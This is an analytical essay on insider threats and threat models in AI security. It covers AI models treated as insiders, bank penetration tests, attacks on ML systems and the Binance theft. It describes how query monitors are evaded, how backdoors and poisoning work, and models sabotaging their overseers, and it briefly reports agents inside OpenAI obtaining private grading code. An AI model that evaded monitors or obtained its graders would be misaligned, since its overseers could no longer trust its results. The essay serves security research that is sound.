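| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | None named, but security should roughly match RAND's level 4, which includes the insider measures of level 3 |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage while people rely on them heavily | The AI systems themselves |
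| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Malicious employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, and AI systems |

The last row goes well beyond the standard of 2025. It requires a strong argument that even the best-placed insider could not use the company's models to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for employees who might secretly modify a model.

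These are recommendations for the industry, however, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. For the first two rows, it plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so its promises there probably still exclude sophisticated insiders. For the last row, it plans to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, which explicitly include both people and AI systems.

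Because the chief executive counts as an insider, and normally gives final approval to the company's risk reports with one other officer, somebody else has to provide a check. The policy provides for anonymous complaints by staff, gives a separate trust the power to request outside reviews, and requires at least 200 employees to see the unredacted reports. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see them. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Narrowing it is itself a precaution against insiders, since fewer people could leak a report, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice something wrong in one.

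### The leg-up in European bank tests

A bank's security policy lists the attackers the bank should withstand, and a threat-led penetration test checks whether it can. Hired testers study the groups that threaten the bank, then use those groups' methods against its live systems. The European Central Bank published a framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, in May 2018 and updated it in January 2025 (ECB, 2025). The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law adopted in December 2022, provides for these tests across the financial sector. A separate regulation (European Union, 2025) gives the detailed rules and follows the TIBER-EU method.

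One company gathers intelligence on likely attackers, and testers turn it into scenarios and carry them out. According to the ECB, a control team inside the bank manages the test, while a team at the supervising authority checks that it meets the framework's requirements. The updated framework also requires "purple-teaming", an exercise in which the testers and the bank's defenders work together.

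If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a leg-up, which is information or access that lets them continue, such as a description of the internal network or an ordinary employee's account. The control team is well placed to decide whether to give one, since it runs the test from within the bank and knows what the testers have tried. The testers keep both the control team and the authority informed of their progress. The authority's involvement matters because a bank that wanted a flattering result could leave the testers stuck.

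Testers are given a leg-up because, unlike criminals, they have a deadline. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of getting into a bank in any given week. Testers with twelve weeks would get in about 22 per cent of the time, while a real attacker would succeed 65 per cent of the time within a year and 88 per cent within two. If testers spent all twelve weeks outside, the bank would learn nothing about whether an intruder could reach its payment system. Granting them access after a few weeks makes up for the extra months a real attacker could spend trying to get in.

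The substitution is imperfect because the calculation assumes that the attacker's weekly chance of success never changes and that nobody notices the failed attempts. A bank that detected them in the third month could close the gap, and a real attacker would then never get the access that the testers were given. A leg-up can also give testers more access than a real attacker would have gained by persisting. A criminal might need a few months to steal an ordinary account, but might need years to steal an administrator's account or never manage it.

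A test with a leg-up also no longer measures how hard it is to get in. The chance of a successful attack is

P(success) = P(entry) × P(reaching the target, given entry)

and once the bank has granted entry, the test bears only on the second factor. Imagine two banks in which an intruder reaches the payment system 80 per cent of the time. If attackers get into the first 5 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent of the time, the overall chances are 4 and 72 per cent. Testers who received an account at each bank would probably report much the same thing about both. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how long the testers had tried without help, what they received, and which later steps depended on it.

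A malicious employee already has access, so P(entry) is 1 and the access granted to testers is a realistic starting point. A leg-up can therefore turn a test of outsiders into a partial test of insiders. The test is only partial because an account or network plan does not give testers an employee's knowledge of the bank's routines or the trust of colleagues.

RAND's security levels also include access for testers, but this access is planned from the start. At level 3, a company should hire an elite outside team, give it access to the system's design and code, and have it test insider threats. RAND includes this access because some attackers will have it. A bank gives testers a leg-up only after they have tried to advance by themselves, so its test can still yield some evidence about the outer defences.

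### Models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) argues that every company should count AI models as insiders. He says companies now give models access to sensitive data and let them take important actions, although nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, and does not assume that models are malicious. He asks how to contain models whatever their aims are, and sets aside the problem of giving them the right aims.

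By October 2026, Anthropic's policy already counted AI systems as insiders, but Anthropic is mainly concerned with catastrophic sabotage, most immediately at companies that build advanced models. Nadella's argument applies to any business that lets a model use its systems. It covers accidents as well as sabotage, and the insider may have no hostile intention and no outside attacker behind it. RAND's 2024 grades instead describe hackers, criminals, spies and disgruntled employees, and treat the model as something to steal.

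Many of Nadella's remedies come from managing powerful employees, such as limited privileges and activity logs. In November 2026 he told an audience in Sydney that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026). An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella also insists that the controls on a model's access and actions sit outside the model, following a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. Ostrovsky and Yung relied on a similar separation when they required restart hardware that their mobile attacker could not tamper with.

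Other measures against human insiders transfer less well to models. Background checks and the threat of dismissal or prison have no obvious equivalent for a model. Insiders are also harder to count. A company can list the 30 people allowed to use its weights, but it may run thousands of copies of one model, and an input that hijacks one copy may hijack the rest. Requiring approval from two parties adds little if the same model acts as both.

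Nadella proposes that no single model should be indispensable to an important result or check its own work. Using different models should help, but Jain and colleagues found that some attacks carry over from one model to another.

He also warns that using one opaque model to watch another produces "nested black boxes". He accepts that models can test each other, but wants every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development logs faces this problem, because the AI reading the logs may share the faults of the systems it monitors. People could read a sample of the logs, but they could not read every action at a company whose agents take millions a day. Such a company would have to reserve human review for irreversible actions and hold each one until somebody approved it.

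## What attackers get in practice: a survey and two incidents

Security standards and bank tests rely on expert judgement about who could get inside. Evidence on what attackers get comes mainly from surveys of how accessible companies' systems are and from investigations after break-ins.

### What companies leave open

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. They recruited from April to July 2023 through personal contacts, posts on Twitter and LinkedIn, direct messages and Slack groups for machine-learning practitioners. Respondents were anonymous and unpaid, and each described one project. About half had models in production, and about three-quarters worked for companies based in North America or Europe.

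Grosse and colleagues then compared the answers with the access that six much-studied attacks require. Evasion appears twice in the table because it has a white-box and a black-box form.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Systems where outsiders have the necessary access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data so that the model performs worse | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Alters training data so that a trigger causes a wrong answer | 4.7% |
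| Evasion, white-box | Uses the model's parameters to find an input that it gets wrong | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Does the same using only the model's outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Builds a copy of the model from its outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 37.3% |
| Property inference | Works out features of the training data from the model's parameters | 4.8% |

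These are shares of all 271 respondents. A quarter of them skipped at least one of the four main questions about access, so the shares among those who answered are higher.

Every attack was possible in at least some cases, but the access it needed was often rare. Outsiders could see the model's outputs in 49 per cent of cases and submit inputs in 40 per cent, but could access the model itself in only 8 per cent and the training data in 7 per cent. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker".

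As part of their case, they note that eight of 11 black-box evasion attacks in an earlier review needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of respondents set a limit in that range. This comparison makes the attacks look less practical than they are, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more. About 24 per cent of respondents allowed more than 1,000, over half of those who allowed any queries.

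The criticism of poisoning research is stronger. Most of the studies Grosse and colleagues considered altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, or more. Half the respondents took less than 10 per cent of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, and most of those took none. An attacker would rarely control all the public data a company uses, so assuming that they can alter this much training data is often unrealistic, as is assuming the largest shares of compromised clients in federated learning.

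The survey covers only the access that respondents knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. Among those who said outsiders could not reach their training data, at least 42 per cent took some of it from public sources. Almost half of all respondents adapted third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor. The survey also could not measure what an attacker might reach with a stolen password.

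The survey results are a poor guide to agents built on language models, because the answers are more than three years old and Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. An agent that reads email takes in text from strangers, even if those strangers never see its outputs or weights. A survey of agents would have to ask who can supply the text that agents read and what the agents can do after reading it.

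### A model inside a larger system

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that threat models generous to the attacker have held back useful defences. The usual test assumes an attacker who knows the defence and has unlimited queries, and it leaves out the monitoring that the rest of the system could provide. Login systems, for example, lock an account after several wrong passwords.

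The main example, published in 2023, is an attack by a partial insider at a hospital. A doctor or nurse wants to open a patient's record without alerting a program that looks for unusual access, so they open other records as cover. The attack assumes that the employee has white-box access to the detector and knows all or part of the access log. When the employee knew the whole log, all the cover requests escaped detection and the success rate for the target record was 77 per cent. When they knew 30 per cent of it, only a quarter of the cover requests escaped detection, but the success rate for the target record fell only to 70 per cent.

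Eykholt and colleagues point out that 30 per cent of one week's log is about 24,700 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would witness about 140. An IT employee might have the log and the detector, but could then bypass the detector. Counting one request per patient is crude, since staff may open a record several times, but that would hardly close a gap of more than a hundredfold. The employee's position in the hospital is realistic, so the objection applies only to the artefacts the attack assumes the employee has.

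One study put a monitor in front of an image classifier to show how the surrounding system can help defend against attacks. The monitor raised an alarm if a query closely resembled one of the previous 50, because attackers usually search by making small changes to the same picture. Without the monitor, the attacks always succeeded eventually. When the monitor was combined with a classifier trained on attacked images, a gradient attack succeeded in 7 of 100 trials, and an attack that used only the classifier's outputs succeeded in 13.

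Eykholt and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the monitor and sent harmless pictures between the attack queries. With 35 rounds of harmless pictures each time, the gradient attack succeeded in 25 trials. They report that with more than 35 rounds it succeeded almost every time. The monitor therefore mainly means that the attack takes longer and needs more queries, though an attacker who underestimates how many harmless rounds are needed sets off the alarm.

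The gradient test oddly requires an attacker who can compute gradients to search through the monitored service, although such an attacker normally has a copy of the model and can search in private. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker without a copy could build a surrogate using ordinary-looking queries, but they did not test this.

Eykholt and colleagues give thin evidence that reviewers reject useful defences. They cite two papers rejected by the ICLR conference in 2020, but do not claim that either defence worked. A reviewer of one paper complained that the defence only made attacks harder to design. The researchers who wrote the other asked what stronger attack they should try and got no answer. Eykholt and colleagues also count 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023, but without submission numbers, this does not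 show that reviewers were biased.

### What robustness costs

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also look beyond the model, but their argument is about cost. A robust model, one trained to resist attacks, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors cost the same, robustness is worthwhile only if

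z < A × p

If a model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, its robust version must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Training the robust version also takes more computation, often 100 to 1,000 times as much.

Raff and colleagues recognise that a successful fraud may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs k times as much, the same reasoning gives

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

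With k = 10, the company in the example could accept a loss of 8.7 percentage points instead of 0.95. The advice to avoid robust models therefore depends heavily on what a successful attack would cost.

They suggest cheaper protections. A company can digitally sign each training example together with its label, so that later tampering can be detected. It can also have people check a random sample of the model's predictions and require a credit card from anyone who wants to use the model.

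Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks "impractical" for the average company, because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. Someone inside a hospital's systems could change a diagnosis in a patient's record instead of subtly altering a scan to fool a model. Raff and colleagues based this rating on low probabilities that they assigned using their own judgement. They accept that robustness is useful as a second line of defence after a break-in, and for products such as antivirus software, which attackers can buy and take apart.

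This is a reasonable guide to which protection a company should buy first, but it does not justify testing robust models against weak attackers. Raff and colleagues would use a robust model mainly in situations where the attacker has a copy of it.

### The case for an informed enemy

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, defend the older assumption that the enemy will learn how a system works. They concede that hiding a well-built system's design can make it harder to attack, because the attacker has to work out the design first. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it can give the owner false confidence and it stops outsiders from finding faults that an attacker may find anyway.

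Hall and colleagues illustrate the value of outside scrutiny with anonymised data. Organisations once published film-viewing histories and census records, believing that removing names protected the people in them. Researchers then identified individuals in several such collections. Hall and colleagues say these demonstrations made organisations more careful, though nobody could take back the data already published. By this reasoning, a large number of attack papers is partly a sign that research is working.

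They also see limits to openness in AI. Publishing training data can expose private information, and publishing the measure a system optimises can help people game it. They know of no good parallel in security research to the second problem.

The two sides agree on much. Hall and colleagues do not ask defenders to disclose everything, and Eykholt and colleagues say that a defender should probably always assume the attacker suspects some form of detection. The principle that the enemy knows the system covers only the system's design, so a tester must still justify giving a nurse the hospital's access log or a stranger unlimited queries.

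The main disagreement is over how much credit a defence deserves if it works only until the attacker learns some detail. Eykholt and colleagues argue that having to find out the length of the monitor's memory slows the attacker down and may expose it. Hall and colleagues reply that such secrecy may be a bonus but should not be the main protection. Hall and colleagues' view is more convincing for a fixed setting like this one. However, some of the monitor's protection does not depend on secrecy. If it remembered 50,000 queries from each account instead of 50, an attacker who knew this would still have to send tens of thousands of harmless queries between attempts or open many accounts.

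They also differ on who has to provide the evidence. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers who publish an attack to explain how a real attacker would get the necessary access. Hall and colleagues want defenders to plan for the design becoming known. Some of the cases Eykholt and colleagues collected support Hall and colleagues' view. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, left source code and passwords exposed on a misconfigured server. Proofpoint, an email security company, included its spam detector's scores in the emails it scanned, which let researchers build a surrogate of the detector. Researchers reported both leaks, but a criminal could have found them too.

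### How outsiders got inside Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to the company's investigation, they had spent the previous five months gaining an inside position.

According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

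In September, someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the company's supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Binance's security software missed it, and the attackers removed traces of the break-in, as Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*.

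On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to send transactions through the service that authorises payments from the exchange's wallets. The first transactions moved almost $400 million. Binance noticed and began to investigate, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left before it could stop the theft, and dozens of further transactions followed. The company later said it lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access. Binance and other platforms froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

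The attackers may never have had the wallets' private keys, the secrets that authorise payments. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any had leaked. Access to a service that could use the keys was enough. Measures that stop an employee from copying a secret, such as those RAND recommends for model weights, would not prevent this kind of theft unless they also limited how the employee could use the secret.

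In threat-model terms, the attackers first gained knowledge of the team, then control of one computer, and then control of two more along with the credentials they needed. They used what they learned from earlier targets to choose later ones, much like an adaptive attacker in cryptography. Replacing the first computer removed their control of it but not their knowledge. The number of machines mattered much less than what those machines could authorise. The attackers also prepared for months, which supports giving bank testers a leg-up, since few tests last that long.

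Most of the methods were familiar. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) calls fake job interviews a well-known hacking technique, and Greig compares the tactics with dozens of North Korean attacks over the previous five years. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in *The Jerusalem Post* in November 2026 that the only new element was the hijacking of the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI. That is plausible, but the attackers may still have used AI for those steps. The published accounts don't make clear how much the tool helped, or whether the attackers could have reached the two developers without it.

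Most of this account comes from Binance, which has an interest in presenting the attack as sophisticated. The company has hired a security firm to check its findings. The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, but North Korea denies involvement.

### What two incidents can show

An attacker can also start with inside access. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), agents already running inside the company obtained private grading code in July 2026.

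The two incidents show that attackers can gain an inside position at a well-funded company and that insiders can obtain defender artefacts. A threat model that rules out either as unrealistic is wrong, at least for companies like these. The Binance theft also supports Raff and colleagues' view that attackers with good access take the easiest route. The thieves had the right credentials, so they did not need to alter inputs subtly to fool a classifier, and they are not known to have done so.

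Neither incident shows how often such attacks happen. Both became public because they were serious enough for the companies to disclose, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed or went unnoticed elsewhere. Binance is also an unusual target, because few companies hold billions of dollars that a thief can move within minutes.

Binance says it stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean attackers in 2026. If the theft was the only success in 58 attempts, the success rate was about 1.7 per cent. At that rate, a company facing 58 independent attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one successful attack. But the attempts were probably not independent, and Binance could not count any that it missed. The 57 may even include the June infection, although the attackers used what they learned from it.

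The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives the share of systems that were open to outsiders, but it covers only access that companies gave knowingly. The incidents show access that attackers took, but not how many other companies they tried and failed to enter. A company can conclude from the incidents that attackers may still get in after dozens of failed attempts, but it can't use them to put a figure on its own risk.
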